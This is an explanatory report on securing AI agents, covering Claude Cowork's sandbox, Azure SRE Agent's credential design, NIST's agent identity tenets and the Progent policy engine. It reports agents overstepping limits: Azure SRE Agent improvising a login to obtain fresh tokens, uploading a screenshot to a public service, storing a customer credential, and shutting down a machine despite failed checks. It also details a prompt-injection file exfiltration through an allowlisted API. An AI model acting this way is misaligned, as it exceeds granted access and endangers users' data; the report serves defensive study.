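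A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, and one inside a permitted folder can point outside it. Anthropic warns that the software must follow the link before checking the path, because checking only the link's own location could approve access to a file outside the folder. Companies can also restrict which folders employees may mount.

The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session. Anthropic can revoke the token to end a suspicious session without cancelling the user's own login.

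Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in the design. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic kept them small because the outer two provide most of the protection.

### Why the agent loop moved out

In the first version of Claude Cowork, the agent loop and the code both ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine could let a command bypass its limits, whereas Claude Code's harness can make exceptions.

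But under this arrangement, if the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork froze, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Now, if the virtual machine is unavailable, shell commands fail but the file and web tools keep working, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Code execution therefore fails closed, unlike Claude Code's sandbox in its default setting.

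Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the agent's code can reach. That is convincing for shell commands but less so for the tools that moved with the loop. In local sessions, the file tools now read and write files in connected folders on the host, and a permission system in the application enforces the folder rules. A mistake in that system could expose anything the desktop application can open, whereas a mistake in a file tool under the old design could reach only what Cowork had mounted.

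Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and broke when an update changed the software they relied on. Some could never have worked there because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database. Local servers now run on the host like any other software the user installs, without the virtual machine's limits. Administrators can disable them on company devices. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, warns that local servers may have excessive access and recommends a central list of approved ones.

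### From the desktop to Anthropic's servers

In July 2026, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers so that work could continue after the user closed the laptop. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that since 6 October, all new tasks on individual plans have run there, and users cannot choose to run them locally. Local sessions remain for organizations' existing desktop deployments. Anthropic's government edition also keeps the local virtual machine, which runs all of Claude's code and shell commands.

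Anthropic creates Cowork's cloud sandbox for one session and then destroys it, as it does with claude.ai's containers. The agent loop and the code it executes both run inside the sandbox. All traffic leaves through an external proxy that the code cannot reconfigure, and the tokens for connected services stay outside the sandbox.

The cloud session can still reach the accountant's folder. When a task needs a receipt, the session requests it through the desktop application, which must be open and checks the user's permissions before each call. Anthropic's servers then receive a copy of that file. Moving to the cloud takes the agent's code off the user's machine but sends more of the user's data to Anthropic.

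### A permitted destination and the wrong account

On 14 January 2026, two days after the preview began, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed a way to get files out of Cowork's virtual machine. Willison (2026) summarized the disclosure the same day in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork allowed outbound traffic only to listed domains. One of these was Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs in order to work and which also lets customers store files in their accounts.

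In the demonstration, a file in the user's folder contained a prompt injection. The agent followed it and sent other files from the folder to Anthropic's interface using the attacker's account. Nothing broke out of the virtual machine. The proxy let the request through because the destination was on the allowlist, even though the account was not the user's.

This resembles Hardy's confused deputy, in which Tymshare's compiler misused its own authority over the billing file. The Cowork agent instead used the user's authority to read the files and the attacker's to deliver them. Each action was valid by itself, but no component checked whether the two should be combined.

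The old proxy passed any request to an allowed host. After Anthropic's fix, the proxy also requires requests to Anthropic's API to carry the session token that Anthropic issued to that particular virtual machine. It rejects any other account's key and blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data on the caller's behalf. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make these checks, whereas Claude Code's local proxy by default checks only the hostname. Anthropic placed the Cowork proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

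Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in claude.ai in October 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he suggested the same remedy, that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic first closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, then told him after he published that it was in scope. Cowork still had the problem when it launched. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine in response.

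The early classification seems to have been a mistake. Better training might make the agent less likely to follow the injected text, but the network rule would still have allowed the upload whenever the training failed. Anthropic later wrote that the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect in this case, as in the February exercise with the deceived employee. That comparison is weak because the February instruction came from the user, while this one came from a file, and defences against prompt injection are meant to detect instructions in files.

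Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. When it allowed its own interface, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Code-hosting sites and shared document services carry the same risk, because strangers have accounts there too. Anthropic could fix its own interface because it issues the tokens and knows what a legitimate request contains. For each of the other services, someone would have to write a separate check or leave the service off the list.

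Some traffic may also bypass the list. Harmonic Security reports that Cowork's egress settings do not cover web fetches, web searches or MCP connections, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* says the same about web fetches and searches. But according to Anthropic's architecture overview, the local agent loop handles web fetches, and the permission system around it enforces an organization's egress settings. An administrator who relies on those settings to restrict web fetches would need to test them.

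### Did the standard components hold?

Anthropic says that the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters across its products proved dependable in its incidents, while the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. It therefore advises other builders to be wary of custom components.

The outside reports are consistent with the first half. PromptArmor and Rehberger both disclosed attacks that did not require breaking a kernel or hypervisor. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, which probed Anthropic's separate hosting service for agents, found "genuine depth" along with "some surprising gaps". *Agent Sandbox Architectures* describes a similar imbalance in Docker's sandbox for agents, which puts a solid microVM boundary around the workspace but leaves outbound traffic broadly open by default.

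These few cases show only that attackers had an easier route. An attacker who can send files out through an allowed domain has no reason to use a rare hypervisor flaw. Firecracker's designers also allowed for their boundary failing, so they start each Firecracker process inside a further sandbox, called a jailer, before the guest boots.

The second half of the lesson may misplace the fault. Anthropic's proxy correctly applied its rule, and a widely used commercial proxy with the same list of hosts would have passed the same request. The error was deciding that a hostname was enough to identify a safe destination. Replacing custom code with mature code would not correct that kind of decision, and every builder has to decide for itself what an agent may reach.

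Anthropic's account is still useful evidence because vendors seldom publish this much detail. Willison praised it for this, saying he finds it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without detailed documentation.

### What security software can no longer see

Companies commonly install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that isolates the agent's code also blocks the monitoring software, so EDR can detect only a single hypervisor process. EDR cannot monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the company's computers.

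Anthropic first let administrators export event logs after the fact, which it concedes is not live monitoring. Harmonic Security says that since 26 August 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full Cowork transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for oversight tools. The API's activity feed starts only when someone enables it, so a company that turns it on after an incident has no feed covering the incident. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data get no records of local sessions from the API.

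Anthropic also points out that after injected text leads an agent to send data away, the log may show only a successful, authorized call. It therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes how Enterprise customers can do this with their own server, which examines each prompt and tool response. Claude's service blocks whatever the server rejects. This restores some live control over what enters the model's context, but it does not show what a program does inside the virtual machine between tool responses, which is the kind of activity EDR monitors.

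### Should isolation depend on the user?

Anthropic chooses among these designs by matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. An office worker usually can't read a shell command and judge whether to allow it, as a developer can, so the boundary should hold without relying on the user's judgment.

Anthropic advised Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison objected that this was unfair to people who do not program, and PromptArmor quoted him in agreement. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) repeated the criticism and noted that Anthropic was encouraging people to let Cowork organize their desktops while warning them to keep sensitive files away from it.

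The part about developers has weaker support. Developers who can judge a command may not do so on the hundredth prompt, and Claude Code's users approve almost every prompt. Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, although they interrupt the agent more often. That may be good supervision, but it requires someone to be watching when the agent goes wrong.

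In *Agent Sandboxing and Secure Code Execution*, software engineer Pan (2026) proposes matching isolation to risk instead. Pan distinguishes five levels of isolation and blames most security incidents with agents on a mismatch between the level chosen and the danger. Security engineer akingscote (2026) likewise argues in *Sandboxing and AI* that the right sandbox depends on the job. According to akingscote, an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a local coding agent, while tests of an agent's hacking ability need several layers of containment and monitoring.

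The two rules conflict when a developer has keys to a company's live systems. Anthropic's rule permits the lighter sandbox because the developer can read commands. But a mistake in those systems could do far more damage than one in a folder of receipts, so Pan's rule calls for stronger isolation. Risk seems the better starting point, because a user's skill changes how likely a bad action is to get through but not how much harm it does afterwards. Anthropic's rule works best as a minimum requirement that protection should not depend on an approval prompt when users cannot judge the action.

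Cowork does not fully meet that minimum. In its product comparison, Anthropic lists Cowork as not relying on the user, but Cowork asks before permanently deleting files. On individual plans, it can also click and type in the user's own applications. Harmonic Security quotes Anthropic as saying there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications" in this case, and the main protection is a permission prompt for each application. Since October, Anthropic has directed individual users to Claude Code if they want new tasks to stay on their own computers, and Claude Code is designed for users who can judge a shell command.

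## How agents hold credentials, from Azure SRE Agent to NIST's tenets

A sandbox can keep a developer's keys away from an agent, but the agent still has to log in to the services it uses. The failing-test agent, for example, cannot push its fix without a credential that the repository server accepts. Microsoft faced a harder version of this problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in live cloud systems (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal, describes how a year in production changed the agent's design.

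Microsoft rejected two obvious arrangements. Standing credentials, which stay valid whether or not a task needs them, let the agent work unattended, but they also give a mistake or an injected instruction the same access. Requiring a person to approve every meaningful action is safer but saves little work, because that person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Microsoft therefore moved control into the runtime, the software that starts the agent's tools and connects them to outside services. The runtime grants access for each task, ends it afterwards and blocks forbidden actions regardless of what the model outputs.

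### Four failures without an attacker

Microsoft traces the redesign to four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's short-lived GitHub token expired during an early test. The harness should have supplied a new one, but the agent could read the harness's source code. It rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the sign-in and saved the new tokens for later use.
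- The agent had to interpret a screenshot and had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The picture was test data, but a customer's could have left the same way.
- During an investigation, the agent came across a credential in a customer's repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory, along with a note to leave it alone.
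- The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent shut the machine down anyway, because the situation resembled an earlier one in which that had been safe.

The improvised login and the uploaded screenshot both happened because Microsoft had put the harness, the credentials and the model's code on one machine with an open network, a layout it inherited from coding assistants. Microsoft now keeps the harness and the agent's reasoning in a trusted runtime, and runs tools and code in a separate microVM for each agent. A boundary outside the microVM blocks all outbound traffic unless a rule allows it.

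Hiding the agent's own credentials would not have protected the memorized credential, which reached the agent as ordinary text in a repository. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognized secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

Neither change would have prevented the virtual machine shutdown. The agent had valid access and acted on incomplete evidence, through a route the approval policy did not cover. Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. Changes therefore still need the review that Mehta and Agarwal find so burdensome, while Microsoft builds a separate check that rates each action's risk.

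### One push, from request to expiry

Suppose a developer asks Azure SRE Agent to push a fix to one branch. The design handles the request in six steps:

1. The runtime looks up the developer's role and uses it to decide which tools, resources, memory and credentials the session can use.
2. The model, which runs outside the microVM, issues a tool call for `git push`. A push is a change, so it waits for approval.
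3. After approval, the runtime starts a new process in the microVM. Git asks for a login in its usual way and receives a handle, a string that stands in for the credential and has no value anywhere else.
4. Git sends its request with the handle. A proxy outside the microVM checks that the handle belongs to the active tool call, that the destination and operation match, and that the handle is unused.
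5. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request to GitHub.
6. When the request finishes, the handle stops working. The process then ends along with every process it started, as Microsoft's *Security overview* explains.

The real credential never enters the microVM or the model's context, so the agent cannot leak it. A second push needs a new handle. Git needs no changes, which matters because the agent also uses many other standard tools that are designed to handle their own logins.

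The agent may retain what it has learned after its access expires. Microsoft's *Security Overview* for the service states that it discards raw query results but keeps a history of tool calls, with summarized results, in the conversation thread.

Microsoft also reports recently closing two gaps. The agent could still perform an action blocked in one tool by using another execution channel, which is a failure of complete mediation. An MCP server could also expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. The account gives no figures on how often the new controls stop a harmful action, so it is better evidence of how the old design failed than of how well the new one works.

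### What each kind of credential protects

Azure SRE Agent's handles are specific to its runtime, but most of the ideas behind them have standard equivalents. Fisher and Galluzzo, identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), review several in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post. They argue that companies rushing to deploy agents are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords and leaving permanent keys in configuration files.

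**Short-lived tokens.** A token is a string that a service accepts in place of a password. A permanent API key works for anyone who finds it and often gives access to everything the service offers. A token that expires in minutes gives a thief less time, but it can still be stolen, and something has to renew it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived one is effectively a long-lived secret. Microsoft's improvised login shows another risk, that an agent whose access runs out may look for more. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

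**Tokens bound to their holder.** Most tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key pair. The program keeps the private key and uses it to sign a short statement with each request, naming the address and the type of request. The service checks the signature against the public key linked to the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot produce a valid signature. DPoP does not help if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent can still sign.

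**Delegated OAuth tokens** let a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. Under the OAuth 2.0 standard, the developer signs in to an authorization server and approves a list of scopes, such as permission to write to repositories. The server then issues the program a token for those scopes. An extension called token exchange can produce a token that names both the developer and the program acting for them. Delegation removes the need for credential sharing, which NIST found was already common with agents. However, scopes are often coarse, and one for writing to repositories gives the failing-test agent access to far more than one branch.

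**Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)** is an OAuth extension that replaces a broad scope with a structured description of the access, such as "push to this branch of this repository". It addresses excessive access if the service can interpret and enforce the description. If the model writes the description, text in a bug report could influence what the agent asks for, so either the developer or a policy outside the model has to catch requests for access the task doesn't need.

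**Transaction tokens.** One request may pass through several services or agents, and a later one may have no record of who started it. A transaction token is a short-lived signed record that carries the original user and purpose along the chain. According to NIST, the specification's developers want rights to shrink at each handover. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth usually covers one program acting for one user, but identity and scope can fragment when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. A record of the chain does not show whether agent B interpreted the task correctly.

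**SPIFFE workload identity.** The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) identifies running programs. A local service checks facts about a process, such as the machine and account it runs under, and gives it a short-lived document that proves its identity. Nobody has to place a starting password in the agent's environment, and an impostor program cannot easily obtain the document. But an agent that follows an injected instruction is still the genuine program, so it can still prove its identity. SPIFFE provides only authentication, which establishes who is making a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates this from authorization, which establishes whether they may make it.

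MCP's authorization rules for servers reached over the web build on OAuth and require each server to accept only tokens issued for it. Local servers usually take credentials from their own environment, which puts those credentials beside the agent's code. MCP's elicitation feature can also send the user a request for more information during a task. NIST warns that such a request could be for a password, which the agent could then use to impersonate the user. The protocol advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user who wants the task finished may answer anyway, just as Microsoft's researcher completed the login.

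### When a credential proxy becomes a confused deputy

A credential proxy, such as Azure SRE Agent's, sits outside the sandbox and adds the secret to the agent's requests. This prevents the agent from copying the secret, and for services that accept only permanent API keys, Thakker considers it the only way to keep the key out of the agent. But the agent can still use the secret through the proxy. An injected instruction in the bug report might make the failing-test agent request a push to the main branch, and a proxy that adds the developer's credential to every request would authenticate that push.

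Like Hardy's compiler, such a proxy holds authority that whoever wrote the bug report lacks, and it uses that authority on a request the writer shaped. Thakker treats the proxy as a concentration of authority that needs its own limits. It should verify which agent is calling, obtain a credential scoped to that call and send it only to listed destinations. A single credential shared by all agents would defeat much of this, because the service could not tell the agents apart. If the proxy forwards the user's token to further services, each one becomes another place where the token can be stolen.

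Microsoft's handles meet most of these conditions. A handle issued for pushing to one repository will not work for another repository or for a public page on the same site. This is stricter than a list of allowed hostnames, which Microsoft considers insufficient because a thief would often send a stolen credential to a site the agent needs anyway.

The runtime still decides what each handle permits. If the model requests a push to the main branch and the runtime issues a matching handle, the proxy will detect no mismatch. Before issuing the handle, the runtime therefore has to compare the requested push with what the developer may do and what the task requires, using information that the bug report cannot change. To prevent uploads like the one that took files out of Claude Cowork, the proxy would also have to reject requests that already carry somebody else's credential.

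### The failing-test agent's rights as sets

Thakker proposes a rule for an agent working on behalf of one person, such as a developer. The agent has its own identity, each request also carries the person's identity, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. If A is the agent's rights and D is the developer's, the effective permission is E = A ∩ D.

Suppose a company runs one coding agent for its website and payments teams, and this developer is on the website team.

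| Right | Agent (A) | Developer (D) | Effective (A ∩ D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the website's bug reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install packages from the registry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push to side branches of the website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push to the website's main branch | No | Yes | No |
| Open the company's cloud account | No | Yes | No |
| Push to side branches of the payments system | Yes | No | No |

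The intersection prevents the agent from gaining the developer's access to the main branch or the cloud account, and it prevents the developer from using the agent to change the payments system. Microsoft warns about the second danger, that a low-privilege user could use a shared agent's rights. Its rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent may never widen it. Microsoft also applies this rule to memory, because one user could otherwise teach the agent something that later affects a more privileged colleague's session.

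E is still broader than the task needs, since it covers every side branch of the website and every bug report. Let T be the rights needed for this task alone, which are to read one report, install one package and push to one branch. The stricter permission is A ∩ D ∩ T. RAR can express T, and a single-use handle can enforce it for one call, but how to work out T in advance is still unsolved.

A failed deployment at night can start Azure SRE Agent with no person in the conversation. No user's permissions then limit what the agent can do, so its own rights need to be narrow. A deployment checklist on Microsoft's community site recommends read-only access for investigations and limited write access where the company has approved repairs. The person setting this up must be able to assign roles across a whole cloud subscription, but the checklist treats that permission as part of onboarding, separate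 from the rights the agent keeps.

The calculation also does not account for why the agent is making a request. Surapani and colleagues describe two graphs that a system should consult together. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and it yields A, D and their intersection. The provenance graph records where the text in the agent's context came from. A push that the developer requested and one prompted by a stranger's bug report can both fall inside E, and only the provenance graph distinguishes them. The review also names limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as a main unresolved gap.

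### What the log records

If the agent uses the developer's own login, the repository server cannot detect that an agent was involved. The table compares the log entry the server might keep in that case with one for an agent that has its own identity.

| Log field | Borrowed login | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The developer | The coding agent |
| On whose behalf | Blank | The developer |
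| Task | Blank | Fix the failing test |
| Action | Push to a side branch | Push to a side branch |

When an agent uses a developer's login, an investigator who has only the log entry cannot tell the agent's push from the developer's. A developer could blame the agent for a push they made, or be blamed for one they never saw. NIST says this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people cannot credibly deny their actions, which is essential for financial transactions and health records. A shared login also makes it difficult to stop the agent, because the company may have to disable the developer's account. With separate identities, it can revoke only the agent's access.

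Log entries can be misleading even when each agent has its own name. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a May 2026 guide from six national cyber agencies, in which an over-privileged agent misuses a trusted identity and leaves logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection". Microsoft therefore asks whether its platform can also record the data an action carried and the evidence that supported it. For the failing-test agent, that would mean linking the push to the bug report that led to it.

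### Whose identity should an agent use?

Treating an agent as an extension of its user has practical advantages. Claude Code and Codex can start work immediately in a developer's account, with the developer's tools and access. The company has no extra accounts to create or keep track of, and the agent can never do more than the developer can. NIST accepts that this is convenient and expects local agents to persist. But it objects that the agent receives far too much access and that nobody can separate its actions from the user's.

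NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and rights, linked to the person or system that operates them. This suits an agent that serves a whole organization, such as Thakker's example of one that sorts support tickets from every customer. It belongs to no single employee, so it should run under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing. For an agent that changes infrastructure at an engineer's request, he wants each request to carry both the agent's and the engineer's identities, and a separate permission for applying a change the agent has proposed.

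An agent that uses only the user's identity gets all of the user's permissions, while a shared agent that uses only its own may give every user all of the agent's permissions. Combining the two identities avoids both problems and preserves the link to a responsible person, so it is the better default for delegated work. However, many of the services that receive the requests can check only one identity, in which case the token issuer or the proxy has to work out which permissions the two identities share before the request arrives.

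Sources also disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. SpruceID, an identity vendor, argues for a persistent identity tied to the organization, with rights that last only for the task. A stable name makes it easier to review an agent's history. However, Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* warns that an identity can remain after a company retires the agent, and that an agent can gain new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. People can also copy an agent at scale, which makes it unclear whether the copies should share a name. SpruceID's approach seems workable if each running copy has its own identifier under the organization's, and if retiring the agent cancels all the copies' identifiers.

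Consumer agents are harder to identify. A shop cannot require a customer's personal agent to register with it, and if the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not know it is dealing with an agent. NIST points to the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords and is in the early stages of work on agent credentials that link back to a user.

### NIST's project and its ten tenets

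In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence sought public comment on agent identity and authorization with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The center asked how agents differ from other software, which standards support them and how organizations should identify them. It also asked whether an agent's identity should persist or exist only for a single task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The project covers agents that take actions but not systems that only generate text, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reported.

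Galluzzo said that around 650 responses arrived, most with dozens of pages of attachments, and that NIST would normally begin this kind of work when standards were more mature. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports him saying that respondents were mainly divided over whether to adapt existing identity standards or replace them, and that more wanted to adapt them. NIST has broadly sided with the larger group. It has since renamed the project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

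On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes their combined requirements, without going through the ten one by one:

- Each agent has an identity of its own, which it does not share with its users or with other systems, and the organization can trace it to whoever launched it.
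- An agent's access is minimal and temporary, and the organization can revoke it.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

The requirement most specific to agents is to keep permissions separate from the model's decisions. If the model can influence its own permissions, for example by judging that an urgent bug justifies wider access, anyone who can persuade the model can expand them. Under NIST's approach, a component outside the model decides access by fixed rules. The failing-test agent's access then stays the same even if a persuasive bug report changes what the agent attempts.

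The same separation means that an agent's restraint does not count as a control. Microsoft's agent wrote itself a note never to use the customer's credential. The note recorded a decision, but the credential still worked, and a later session might have ignored the note or passed the credential on. Deleting the credential from the agent's memory and revoking it at the service would have changed the agent's permissions.

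Fixed rules cannot correct a bad decision that they permit. In the virtual machine shutdown, the agent had permission to shut down machines but was wrong to shut down this one. A rule requiring all five checks to succeed would have stopped it, but only if the runtime had verified the checks instead of accepting the agent's judgment. This limit is probably why NIST presents its tenets as a set. Biometric Update notes that preventing a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

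NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens are available today, but there is no settled way to handle chains of agents, consumer agents, or MCP servers that change after approval. NIST plans laboratory demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide in its SP 1800 series. The guide will contain working examples built from commercial products, with the architectures and build details needed to reproduce them.

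## Progent and Strands Box, which check rules at each action

NIST wants fixed rules outside the model to decide each access. A sandbox does this only in part, because its rules concern what a program can reach. Once the failing-test agent can reach the repository server, the sandbox treats a push to the side branch and a push to the main branch alike. Whether an action is proper depends on its details and the task's, and sometimes on what the agent did earlier.

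A policy engine is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action according to written rules. Progent, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley and two other universities, checks the name and arguments of every tool call. Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, combines a policy engine with an operating-system sandbox and keeps a record of earlier actions that its rules can refer to.

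### The form of a Progent rule

A model's reasoning is free text, which is difficult to check mechanically, but its tool calls have a fixed structure, with a name and typed arguments such as a recipient or an amount. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, therefore apply their rules to the tool calls. Each rule has four parts:

- an effect, which is either allow or forbid
- the name of one tool
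- conditions on the tool's arguments, which can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a text pattern
- a fallback, which sets out what happens if Progent blocks the call

The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do or return an error message to the model. Shi and colleagues used an error message in their experiments that contained the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the user's task with other tools or arguments.

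When a tool call arrives, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules before the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the result. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always has the same outcome.

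### Two rules for the failing test

Suppose the harness gives the failing-test agent one tool for reading bug reports and another for pushing code. Two rules in Progent's form, leaving out the fallback, might be:

```
allow read_issue when { project == "website" and issue == 212 }
allow push when { repository == "website" and branch == "fix-test" }
```

The agent finishes its fix and calls `push` with the repository "website" and the branch "fix-test". Progent finds one rule for `push` and checks the two values against its conditions. Both conditions hold, so Progent passes the call on unchanged.

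Suppose the bug report contains an injected instruction to push to the main branch, and the model follows it. The call meets the rule's repository condition but not its branch condition. No other rule covers `push`, so Progent blocks the call and the model receives the error message. Progent would block the same call if the model had chosen the main branch by mistake.

The policy also blocks every tool it does not list. It has no rule for posting comments, so the agent cannot quote a private key in a public reply. But Progent does not examine the code inside a push, so a bad fix still reaches the side branch.

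### How the policy starts and changes

Few developers would write new rules for every request, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and the list of available tools. The model is not given any emails, web pages or bug reports at this stage, so outsiders can't influence the first draft.

An agent sometimes finds out what a task requires only while doing it. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The drafting model then proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages. When the lookup returns the name "alice", the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient. One of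 the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the drafting model is fooled, it might propose a rule allowing that as well.

Progent handles these proposals according to whether they allow any new tool calls. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed policy. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some calls.

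Progent turns each policy into a logical formula, because a tool may accept endless different arguments and the two sets therefore can't be compared by listing their members. For a tool t with argument values v, the formula Φ(P, t, v) is true when no forbid rule's conditions hold and at least one allow rule's conditions do. For each tool, Progent must then check that Φ(P′, t, v) implies Φ(P, t, v) for every possible v. It uses an SMT solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a counterexample. If the drafting model proposed allowing pushes to every branch whose name starts with "fix-", the solver could find "fix-login", which the new policy allows and the old one blocks, so the update would need approval.

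Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. Injected text may fool the drafting model, but it cannot widen the policy without approval. Users can review each expansion themselves, write approval rules for particular tools, or have Progent accept or refuse all expansions. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, only 6% of updates were expansions.

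The drafting model also reads as little outside text as possible. After a tool call, it first decides whether the policy might need an update, using the request and the call but not the tool's output. It reads the output only if the answer is yes. For a call that writes a file or sends an email, the answer would usually be no, so the model wouldn't read the output.

An organization can add generic policies, which stay fixed across all tasks. Progent checks them before the drafted rules, and a drafted rule cannot override a generic policy's refusal. A company could use a generic policy to forbid pushes to any main branch, no matter what a developer asks for.

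### Progent's results on AgentDojo and ASB

AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel booking and office work with emails, calendars and files. Its attacks place instructions in the text that the agent's tools return, and they succeed if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests similar injections in ten scenarios with five attack templates.

Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft and update the policies in the tests below. To simulate a careless user, they set Progent to approve every expansion.

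| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that on both benchmarks, the GPT-4o agent completed about as many of its users' tasks with Progent as without it. With other agent models, task completion held steady or fell slightly when there was no attack, and improved under attack.

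Rules about tool arguments seem to account for much of this. An earlier defence called tool filter had a model choose the necessary tools before the task began and removed the rest. It stopped fewer attacks and reduced task completion more, because it could only allow or remove whole tools. An agent that must send one payment needs the payment tool, but tool filter cannot limit who receives the money.

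The 1.0% figure does not measure monotonic confinement. Progent approved every expansion in that test, so the solver identified expansions without stopping any of them. The figure shows how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules, combined with strict enforcement of whatever it wrote. Shi and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with other approval settings:

- With the first draft fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.
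- With narrowings applied and all expansions refused, fewer attacks succeeded than with every expansion approved. The drawback is that a task like Alice's to-do list could not finish.
- With a person reviewing the first draft and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments or add a malicious address. Claude Code's users, who approve nearly every prompt, may not be so careful.

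Hand-written rules also did better on ASB, where they cut successful attacks from 3.9% to zero. However, the people writing them knew which tools to trust, and the model did not. Most of the model's failures involved an attack tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without that knowledge. The better result therefore reflects what the people knew more than how well they write rules.

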